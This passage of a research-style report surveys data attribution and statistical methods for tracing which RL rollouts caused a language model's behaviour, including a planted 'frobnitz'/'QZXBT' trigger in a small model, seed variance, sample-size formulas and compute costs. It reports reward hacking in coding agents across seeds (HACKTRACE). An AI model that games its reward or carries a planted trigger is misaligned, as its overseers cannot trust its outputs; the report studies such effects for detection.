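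Liu and colleagues' results show how much the two can differ. They filtered with TracIn scores on HalfCheetah and Ant, the two simulated robots from their retraining test, which also included TracIn.

| Robot | Data needed to match ordinary PPO, after filtering | Rank correlation between scores and retraining effects |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 0.14 |
| Ant | 86% | 0.06 |

On HalfCheetah, filtering saved 42% of the data with scores that barely predicted the effects of retraining. For Ant, the correlation between the scores and the retraining results had a standard error of 0.10, so it could easily be zero. The two tests don't match exactly, since the correlations come from only two rounds of training, but they show that a training improvement can't replace a retraining check.

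Measuring the correlations took many retraining runs. Removing a single record usually has an effect far smaller than the random variation between runs, so Liu and colleagues removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records instead. They retrained 32 times without each subset and averaged the results. This tests whether scores add up correctly over thousands of records, which is easier than finding the one rollout responsible for a behavior.

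TracIn can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Liu and colleagues' example from the lunar landing game, a record that steadies the lander looks harmful when they measure its effect on the next round but helps several rounds later. They found that TracIn tends to overrate records from late in an episode. With stored rollouts held fixed, its scores agreed well with retraining over one round but not over longer periods.

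*A Snapshot of Influence* acknowledges that its scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a record's score doesn't establish what the model would have been like without that record.

### An exact test on a small driving agent

For a very simple learner, an investigator can compute the effects exactly instead of estimating them. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) trained a simulated car that stores what it learns in a table, with one value for each combination of situation and action. Replaying the log of every update reproduces the final table exactly, and replaying it with some updates changed shows what those updates contributed.

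They focused on bad experiences, such as leaving the road or driving too close to another car. In the last stage of training, these made up 75,614 of 344,627 updates. They replayed the log once without these updates and once with the updates but without their penalties. The original agent completed the route from 33 of 40 starting points, and neither agent from the replays completed it from any of them.

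The two kinds of removal had different effects earlier, when the car was learning to drive a loop. The original agent succeeded from all 40 starting points. An agent trained without the bad experiences succeeded from 27, and one trained with those experiences but without the penalties succeeded from only 9. Removing a reward signal can therefore have a different effect from removing the rollouts it applied to, and a score for one may not predict the other.

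Irfan and colleagues also looked for the causes of single decisions. For each of 47 decisions that the altered agents got wrong shortly before failing, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the original agent's better choice. In 46 cases, removing such a group, or only its penalties, made the original agent switch to the failing action. For 25 of the 47 decisions, one experience was enough. In one case, the car braked and steered left at a junction because, in training episode 435, it had driven straight on from the same position and left the road.

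Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed a decision. This is expected with a table, because most experiences affect entries unrelated to the decision. In a language model, every rollout changes weights that affect many responses, so causes are much harder to separate. The method also measures only replay.

### BehaviorTrace: a planted word

Nautiyal (2026) ran the most direct test of such scores on a language model in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, which introduced a test suite called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal planted a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and checked whether gradient-based scores could find the rollouts that had reinforced it.

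The behavior was to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from ten SFT examples over 200 steps, then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The test was whether the scores identified the rollouts that received the bonus, which were the known cause of the behavior.

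Nautiyal ran the experiment with three seeds. On 20 test prompts that contained "frobnitz" but didn't ask for QZXBT, the finished models produced QZXBT 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

A retraining check in a closely matched setup, where the bonus lasted throughout training, confirmed that the boosted rollouts strengthened the behavior.

| Rollouts removed before retraining | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
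|---|---|---|---|
| Those that received the bonus | −35 points | −15 points | −30 points |
| An equal number of others, chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 test prompts, 15 percentage points is a difference of three responses. On seed 0, the model still produced QZXBT about 65% of the time without the boosted rollouts because of the SFT examples, so the bonus was a cause of the behavior but not the only one.

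### The gradient-size confound

Nautiyal first recorded one gradient for each training step and gave every rollout in the step the same score. Cosine similarity, TracIn, and an approximate version of TRAK compared gradients with a target gradient for producing QZXBT. The TRAK version also adjusted for directions that many gradients share. A control ranked steps by gradient size alone, using no information about the behavior. The table shows the percentage of each method's top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus, with the number selected equal to the total number that received it.

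| Ranking | Whole run, seeds 0, 1, 2 | First 200 steps only, seeds 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 40.4, 38.3, 42.1 | 47.3, 45.1, 46.0 |
| TRAK-style | 39.9, 38.4, 41.5 | 48.2, 45.8, 44.1 |
| TracIn | 40.2, 39.2, 41.3 | 47.2, 45.2, 45.2 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2, 39.6, 38.5 | 46.6, 46.5, 45.0 |
| Random ranking | 8.7, 10.0, 8.1 | 47.5, 47.6, 44.3 |
| Expected by chance | 9.4, 9.4, 8.6 | 47.2, 46.8, 43.2 |
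| Best possible with one score per step | 58.2, 57.2, 55.1 | 58.2, 57.2, 55.1 |

Over the whole run, the three targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone did better than all three on two of the three seeds. Within the first 200 steps, every method was close to chance. An investigator who knew only that the bonus applied early and picked rollouts at random from those steps would have been right about 45% of the time, more often than any method was over the whole run.

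GRPO's normalization explains why gradient size works so well. Four rollouts with equal rewards produce no update. If one of them then receives the bonus of 8, the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and a bonus of 0.08 would have produced the same values. Large gradients therefore occur in steps where rewards varied within groups, and the bonus created that variation. The ranking would look much the same if the bonus had rewarded a different word.

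The results in the right-hand column span a narrow range because all the rollouts in a step share one score. This makes it impossible to distinguish boosted rollouts from others in the same step, so even a perfect ranking of steps would reach only 55% to 58%. We can infer little from these near-chance results about how well a method that scores each rollout separately might do.

Nautiyal also included a baseline modeled on *A Snapshot of Influence* that considers only recent rollouts. Over the whole run, it found none of the boosted rollouts, because the bonus had ended hundreds of steps earlier. A method that explains each checkpoint using only rollouts from its own round has to be applied at many points in training to find an early cause.

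It is unclear how much this confound affects the PPO methods above. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. A filter that discards rollouts with negative scores uses only the sign of each score, which doesn't depend on the gradient's size. But influence-guided PPO also weights the remaining rollouts by their scores, so rollouts with large gradients can gain extra weight.

### The fluency confound

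To score rollouts separately, Nautiyal had to generate new ones, because the training logs stored only hashes of the text (short codes computed from it). He sampled new groups of responses from the step-100 checkpoint and tested whether each score ranked responses containing QZXBT above others in the same group.

Recognizing responses that show the behavior is easier than identifying which rollouts caused it. A simple text search could do this perfectly, but the gradient scores did not do it well. On seed 2, cosine similarity reached an AUC of 0.652, or 0.669 after subtracting each group's average gradient, and gradient size reached 0.721. Fluency, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its own response, reached 0.724. For all three seeds, fluency matched or beat every gradient score computed on the same set of responses.

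By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without the word were unusual, and the model tended to give them a lower probability. As a result, a score that only measures how typical a response is will appear to detect the behavior. The effect was weakest on seed 2, where the word was least common, as expected under this explanation.

Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. He also used a cleaner target, the difference between the gradients for two sentences that differed only in whether they contained QZXBT or a neutral word. The table gives the AUC, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

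| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Direction, which an attribution method is supposed to use, beat chance on two seeds. Size also beat chance on two seeds, but not the same two. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction clearly beat both chance and size, and no seed met that standard. When he sampled new responses from the seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. A single run could have supported either conclusion, so one run is not enough for such a test.

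### A signal in single tokens

One result held on all three seeds. Nautiyal computed the gradient for only the tokens of QZXBT, rather than the whole response, and compared it with two targets. The in-context target came from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses, and the constructed target came from putting the word at the start of a reply.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
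|---|---|---|---|
| In context | +0.230 | +0.114 | +0.295 |
| Constructed | −0.027 | +0.002 | −0.111 |

These are cosine similarities, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The in-context target agreed with the token gradient every time, while the constructed target was unrelated to it or pointed the opposite way. The same word evidently requires quite different weight changes in different contexts, so an investigator who writes artificial examples of a behavior could search for the wrong thing.

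The result also helps explain why whole-rollout scores did poorly. QZXBT takes up only a few tokens in a long response, so the gradients for everything else outweigh its contribution. Scoring only the relevant passage of each rollout may work better. This evidence is preliminary, because the token gradient and the in-context target both come from producing the same word, so some agreement between them is expected. A habit such as sycophancy can be spread across a response, so it may have no short passage to score.

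### A checklist, and the limits of the test

Nautiyal turned the findings into a list of checks for anyone evaluating attribution in RL.

- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Before setting a standard for success, work out the best possible result and the result expected by chance, and make sure that there is room between them.
- Use a compressed gradient that covers all the weights. An earlier version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536, which covered about 43 words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary and missed QZXBT entirely.
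- Build the target from places where the behavior actually occurs.
- Compare the method with fluency, and control for it.
- Repeat the test with several seeds and several samples of responses.

The first and fifth checks also apply to earlier results. None of the preference-data experiments in this report compared gradient scores with gradient size alone, although several included retraining checks, which are stronger evidence.

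BehaviorTrace covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one planted word and one RL algorithm. The individual rollout scores come from a single checkpoint, where Nautiyal tested only cosine similarity and gradient size, so TracIn and TRAK might do better. The SFT examples had already taught the association before RL began. The experiment also scored new responses in place of the original training rollouts, so it never individually scored a rollout that had trained the model.

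Another drawback of using a planted word as a test case is that searching the text for QZXBT and checking which rollouts had high advantages would find nearly all the boosted rollouts without gradients. Attribution would be most useful for a behavior whose causes don't resemble it, and BehaviorTrace doesn't include such a behavior.

The retraining check was also limited. It removed rollouts that Nautiyal already knew had received the bonus, so it confirms the planted cause but doesn't test the scores. Testing them would take a retraining check on the rollouts that a method ranks highest, like the one Xiao and Aranguri ran on preference pairs. The scores have been tested even less on larger models. Influence-guided PPO was used on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but its evidence covers accuracy and reasoning quality and doesn't show that a high-scoring rollout taught the model any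 particular habit.

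## Random seeds and the number of runs needed

Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings but different seeds, and they produced the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. The 60-point gap between the first two came from changing only the seed. If the second had instead been a copy of the first retrained without one reward term, the same gap would have looked like strong evidence that the term caused the behavior.

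RL researchers ran into this problem well before they trained language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got clearly different average results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) argued that comparisons based on a few runs are often unreliable and that researchers should report intervals instead of single averages.

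### Where the noise comes from

A measured behavior rate can change for four reasons even if the rewards and data stay the same.

- A different set of test prompts would give a different rate.
- The same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, unless the tester always takes its most probable word.
- The training seed changes the model itself. In the GRPO runs of *WinDOM* (2026), it even chose which 8,000 prompts from a larger pool the model trained on.
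- Hardware can make two runs differ even with the same seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, which can vary with how a GPU groups its work.

Rounding errors matter more in RL than their size suggests. Khatri and colleagues explain that the programs used to generate rollouts and to train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain is a consistent effect of precision and doesn't measure random variation between runs. A researcher can measure how much of that variation comes from the hardware by training twice with the same seed.

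If an experiment has $n$ training runs per arm, $m$ test prompts and $k$ responses to each prompt, the variance of an arm's average rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{n\,m\,k}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs, from seeds and hardware together, and the other two are the standard deviations between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. If both arms use the same prompts, much of the variance between prompts cancels out when the researcher compares them. Adding prompts or responses does not reduce the variance between runs.

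The best use of a budget therefore depends on which part is largest. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated the number of seeds needed for small game-playing agents. Detecting a 10-point difference in how many runs passed a yes-or-no test of learning would take 93 seeds, or 46 if each run's test were repeated three times, because the verdicts were mostly evaluation noise. Detecting a difference of the same size in an average over the whole learning curve would take only 3 seeds. Someone tracing a habit should therefore record its rate in each run, not just whether the model has it.

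### What an error bar over prompts leaves out

Many papers compute a confidence interval by resampling the test prompts. The interval estimates how much one model's rate would change with other prompts. It treats the model as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the rate would change with a second training run.

A single training run can be misleading even when its result is statistically significant. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured whether the models' behavior depended on their reasoning. Every run gave a statistically significant result when tested on its own, but the three effects under the accuracy reward were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed.

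Large test sets can worsen the problem by making the intervals look precise. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) pooled 21,342 question records from two seeds and got a p-value of 0.00027 for gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points. Each method still had only two training runs, and the paper treats its two-seed results only as indicators of variance.

The analysis plan in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) compares two training methods on the same prompts within each seed and averages the differences. It then computes the mean and standard error of those averages across five training seeds, so the sample size is five regardless of the number of prompts.

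Xiao and Aranguri's results on OLMo 2 give a rough idea of how much noise a prompt-based interval can leave out. Removing random preference pairs should hardly affect harmful compliance, but the rates after their three random removals were 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. Each has an interval of about ±0.5 points, and the interval around 8.18% doesn't overlap the other two. The standard deviation of the three rates is 0.84 points, about 3.5 times the standard error implied by the intervals. Some of this spread may come from the removals, since they differed in size (3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs).

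Even a rough standard deviation helps in interpreting the other results. Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores gave a rate of 2.86%, about five standard deviations below the random average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 3.10% to 5.78% when LESS removed more pairs is weaker evidence of a real difference. It is a little over twice the standard deviation expected for a difference between two runs, and that standard deviation comes from only three runs. The gap between LESS and activation scores at 12,000 pairs, 3.10% against 3.30%, is far too small to interpret.

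### How much training runs differ

Accuracy often varies little between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found this for math, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for code, and *PRIOR* (2026) for questions about images, each with three seeds per arm. *What Broke & Why* reports much more variation between its own RL runs, and the planted word in Nautiyal's models varied the most.

| Source | Model size | Measure | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
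|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B | Math accuracy | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| *PRIOR* | 7B | Accuracy on image questions | 0.19 in one arm, 1.08 in the other |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | Code accuracy | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | Code accuracy | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Various | Score | About 5 |
| Nautiyal | 1.5B | Rate of the planted word | 30 |

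A behavior can be much noisier than accuracy in the same models. In one of the 32-billion-parameter code experiments, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for accuracy and 1.3 for the rate of programs that failed by exceeding resource limits. The difference in noise between measures was larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which studied supervised fine-tuning. Its three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the models failed to give an answer in the requested format 10%, 41% and 3% of the time, but all three almost always reasoned in Greek. These three runs overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. The noise therefore has to be measured on the target behavior itself.

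Results may also be far from a bell curve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on stored rollouts with random rewards, in 16 runs. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but one run reached 80%, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. With only three of these runs, an experimenter would have had about a one-in-five chance of including the exceptional one, and would otherwise have seen almost no effect.

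Reward hacking can likewise develop in some runs and not in others. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with ten seeds at each of two values of $\lambda$, apparently the weight on a penalty for cheating.

| | Hacked | Collapsed | Stayed honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 2 | 1 | 7 |

At these rates, one run at each setting would show no difference in hacking 38% of the time and a difference in the wrong direction 6% of the time.

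Khatri and colleagues reduced the number of runs by measuring the noise once. They trained their full recipe three times, found that its estimated ceiling varied by about ±0.02, and used that margin to judge their ablations. This assumes that an ablated recipe is as noisy as the full one. It may not be, since the standard deviations of the two arms in *PRIOR* differ more than fivefold, although with three runs per arm that could be chance.

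### The sample size for BehaviorTrace

The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

- $\Delta$ is the smallest true difference that the researcher wants to detect.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs.
- $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect.
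- $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$.

Nautiyal's three rates have a standard deviation of 0.3. The smallest effect in his retraining check was 0.15, and detecting an effect of that size would take

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.15^2} \approx 63$$

runs per arm, or 126 in total. Halving the effect would quadruple the number. An effect of 0.6, on the other hand, would need only about 4 runs per arm.

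Part of the 0.30 standard deviation comes from using only 20 test prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.10 at a true rate of 0.7. Because variances add, removing this noise completely would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.28, and the number of runs needed from 63 to about 56. Writing more test prompts is worthwhile, but the experiment would still be large.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, which is a bigger weakness. If rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.16 to 1.9. A rate between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the plausible range is 0.16 to 0.5, which would require about 17 to 175 runs per arm. Even with ten runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 31% below the estimate to 83% above it.

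Three runs are especially misleading when they happen to agree, because they understate the variation between seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL in simulated environments, repeated its experiments with 20 seeds. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs had been unusually similar.

The formula also works with less noisy models. *What Broke & Why* uses its standard deviation of 5 points to calculate that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain nearly 100. It also describes a case in which storing a model's weights in 4 bits cut the standard deviation to about a third, and the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. Someone tracing a behavior is less free to change the precision, because that also changes the recipe under investigation.

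### Sharing seeds between the two arms

If the researcher uses the same seeds in both arms, each original run has a partner that saw the same prompts in the same order. Some of the luck is then common to both and cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of $\rho$ between partners, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}.$$

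| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed for BehaviorTrace | 63 | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| Total runs | 126 | 64 | 26 | 14 |

With so few pairs, the formula is slightly optimistic, and a proper t-test needs about two more.

Two RL runs with different rewards soon diverge, even if they share a seed. Suppose a model writes "goblin" whenever the next random number is below 0.30. After one update with a different reward, the threshold in the second run is 0.31. If the next number is 0.305, only the second model writes "goblin," and the rest of its response continues from that word. The two responses earn different rewards, which push the models further apart. If one response is longer, it may also use more random numbers, so later responses no longer receive the same ones.

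The same feedback separates recollection from replay in Rege's analysis. The runs share a prompt order and starting weights, but their rollouts gradually stop matching. A researcher can keep the random numbers aligned by computing them from the training step, prompt and token position. This removes one source of divergence, but two different models will still write different text.

Measured correlations are hard to interpret because they come from so few pairs. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained models with GRPO and a variant on three shared seeds. For the smaller model, the variant's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.98 between the two methods' scores. For the larger model, the implied correlation is about 0.81. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compared two methods on three shared seeds. Across the same six trained models, the two methods'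 scores had a correlation of +0.97 with 256 attempts at each problem, but almost exactly −1 with one attempt.

Nautiyal's retraining check suggests that pairing worked well in that experiment. The drops on the three seeds (0.35, 0.15 and 0.30) have a standard deviation of only 0.10. If that figure were accurate, about 6 pairs would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15. But a t-test on these three drops gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A sensible plan is to run a few pairs first and base the sample size on how much their differences vary, instead of assuming a correlation.

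### Effects on the distribution of models

Comparing averages can miss differences that matter to a developer. Suppose that without a certain reward term, every run produces a model that shows a habit 20% of the time. With the term, four runs in five produce a model that shows it 5% of the time, and the fifth produces one that shows it 80% of the time. The average is 20% in both cases, but the term has added a one-in-five chance of getting a model with the 80% rate.

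Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make such effects part of the definition of influence. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = D\big(P_{\text{all}},\, P_{\text{without } z}\big),$$

where $P_{\text{all}}$ is the distribution, over training runs, of some measurement of the finished model, and $P_{\text{without } z}$ is the same distribution when training omits $z$. The function $D$ compares the two. It can be the difference in their means, the difference in their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

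The choice of measure affects which examples look important. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but the Wasserstein distance ranked a different point first. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data and estimate how each one's final weights would shift if an example counted less, tracking the shift through every update. Adding these shifts to the trained weights gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced. They prove that, with long enough training and under certain conditions, the shifts approach those given by influence functions, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The conditions include a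 learning rate that shrinks over time and training that settles at a local minimum, but not the bowl-shaped loss that the standard derivation assumes.

Other researchers had found that influence functions are bad at predicting the result of removing one training example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing two individual models mostly measures noise. An influence score can therefore be right about the distribution and still fail to predict the next run. However, their experiments use small supervised models and fixed datasets, whereas in RL each example would also affect later data.

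An investigator may instead want to know about one particular model, such as one a company has released. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses this question by holding all the randomness in training fixed, so that only the data weights can change the result. Averaging its estimates over many seeds answers the usual question about the training recipe. A team deciding whether to drop a reward term from its next model needs the answer about the recipe, because the next run will have new randomness.

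### Testing many terms and behaviors

Searching for the cause of a behavior usually involves many comparisons. Suppose a researcher removes eight reward terms one at a time and measures five behaviors each time. If no term affects any of these behaviors and the 40 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125. For BehaviorTrace with a correlation of 0.8, this would raise the number of pairs needed from 13 to about 27. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Mao and colleagues used Holm's method within seven families of related tests,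 with training seeds as the unit of replication.

A researcher who plans to confirm any finding with new runs can use a less strict initial test. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged results, rather than the chance of having any. The follow-up runs need new seeds, because retesting on the original runs would include the same chance variation that may have produced the finding.

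Leave-one-term-out experiments compare every ablation with the same original runs. If those runs happen to show an unusually high rate of the habit, every reward term will seem to have contributed to it. The original recipe therefore needs more runs than any single ablation. With eight ablations, a standard rule is to run it about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as often as each ablation.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

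Corrections for multiple testing only cover the tests a researcher counts. Someone who tries several judges, checkpoints or sets of prompts and reports the clearest result has run more tests than the paper shows. Adding seeds until the p-value drops below 0.05 causes a similar problem. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing down the target behavior, the test, the checkpoint, the number of seeds and the main comparison before training starts.

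Nautiyal had set such rules for BehaviorTrace, including a maximum width of 0.15 for the confidence interval. On one seed, the gradient's direction beat both chance and gradient size, but the interval was 0.152 wide, so he counted the result as inconclusive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* predicted in advance that choosing training examples for their structure would beat random selection by more than 2 points. The difference was half a point, and the paper dropped the claim.

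The plan also has to include a rule for counting failed runs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, if collapsed runs count as runs without hacking, hacking occurred in 7 of 10 runs in one group and 2 of 10 in the other, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07. If collapsed runs are left out, the counts are 7 of 8 and 2 of 9, and the p-value is 0.015. A researcher could defend either rule, so one who chose after seeing the results could choose whether the effect counts as significant.

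## Cost, and use on frontier models

The compute cost of a leave-one-term-out study is the number of runs multiplied by the cost of each:

$$\text{cost} = (K + 1) \times n \times c,$$

where $K$ is the number of reward terms, $n$ is the number of seeds and $c$ is the cost of one run.

DeepSeek's published figures for R1 give a real value for $c$. Training R1 took about 80 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 41,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at \$82,000, assuming a rental rate of \$2 per GPU-hour. With ten reward terms and five seeds, a study at that scale would need 55 runs and cost about \$4.5 million. With the 63 seeds needed at BehaviorTrace's noise level, it would need 693 runs and cost about \$57 million. On the same 512 GPUs, 55 runs would take six months and 693 would take more than six years.

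The easiest way to cut the cost is to use fewer seeds. If both arms use the same seeds and the results of runs sharing a seed have a correlation of 0.8, 13 seeds are enough instead of 63, and the cost falls to \$11.7 million. Running the original recipe, which every ablation relies on, 16 times instead of five raises the cost of the five-seed study only from \$4.5 million to \$5.4 million.

These totals apply only if the habit began in R1's own training and the SFT data stay fixed. DeepSeek made about 600,000 of R1's SFT examples by sampling from a checkpoint of its first RL stage and keeping the correct answers. Removing a reward from that stage would change those examples, so an investigator who reuses the old ones may underestimate the reward's effect. Generating new examples would add about \$10,000 to each run. Repeating the whole project, including the R1-Zero experiment, would cost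 \$294,000 each time, or \$16 million for 55 runs.

### What a run costs

Recent papers report costs well below and well above R1's. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter agent took about 72 hours on four H200 GPUs, and each ablation required about the same amount of compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, six runs with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 67,600 H100-hours. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table lists the cost of all these runs at \$2 per GPU-hour.

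| Run | GPU-hours | One run | 55 runs | 693 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B agent | 288 | \$576 | \$32,000 | \$400,000 |
| 7B code model | 608 | \$1,200 | \$67,000 | \$840,000 |
| 32B code model | 11,264 | \$22,500 | \$1.2 million | \$15.6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 | \$82,000 | \$4.5 million | \$57 million |
| 8B model, very long run | 100,000 | \$200,000 | \$11 million | \$139 million |

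A university group could afford the experiments in the top two rows, at least with five seeds. The last row shows that the length of RL training can affect the cost more than model size does.

Public figures for frontier models are much vaguer. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Both articles take the figure from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The figure is an upper bound on all of training, so the share used for RL can only be guessed.

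Post-training's share of total compute can vary widely. The technical report *EngGPT2* (2026) puts it at 4,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's own RL and other post-training, but it isn't clear whether that budget includes Moonshot's pretraining.

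Pretraining statistics don't show how much compute later training took either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text, does not depend on RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same pretraining loss, according to IT之家, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Later training presumably accounts for most of that gap, but the size of the gap doesn't measure the compute used.

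To turn a guess in FLOP into GPU-hours, an investigator divides by the number of operations a GPU really completes in an hour:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{F}{3600 \times P \times u}$$

Here $F$ is the run's total FLOP, $P$ is the GPU's peak speed in FLOP per second, and $u$ is utilization, the fraction of that peak the run achieves. Utilization is low in post-training because the GPUs spend much of their time generating text token by token or waiting for one another. The totals in *EngGPT2* work out to about 8%, compared with 21% in pretraining. With $u = 0.08$ and $P = 10^{15}$, roughly the peak of an H100, the costs at \$2 per GPU-hour are:

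| RL compute per run | GPU-hours | One run | 55 runs | 693 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 3.5 million | \$7 million | \$380 million | \$4.8 billion |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 35 million | \$69 million | \$3.8 billion | \$48 billion |

So the R1 figures rise by a factor of about 85 in the first case and 850 in the second. Raising utilization from 8% to 20% would cut every figure in the table by 60%.

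Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about \$500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Fifty-five runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP would have taken nearly 8% of that year's budget. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July 2026. The same share of OpenAI's 2024 budget would have been \$300 million for all safety work, which is less than the fifty-five runs would have cost, so safety teams would struggle to fund them alone.

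Some of the necessary runs may already exist. The other 90% of OpenAI's spending included scaling experiments, and Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of the research compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer that tried several reward blends before a release may have saved a model that never trained on the suspect term. Testing that model takes almost no compute, though it usually differs in other ways too.

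### Scoring and storage

Computing attribution scores costs far less than retraining. Xiao and Aranguri priced three ways of ranking OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs, at \$2.50 per H100-hour.

| Method | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 12 | \$30 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 128 | \$320 |
| Language-model judge | – | \$500 |

Computing the activation scores took 36 hours on a consumer graphics card and cost about \$10. If the cost grows in proportion to the parameters a model uses per token, scoring the same pairs with a model like Composer 2.5, which uses 32 billion, could cost about \$140 with activations or \$1,500 with gradients.

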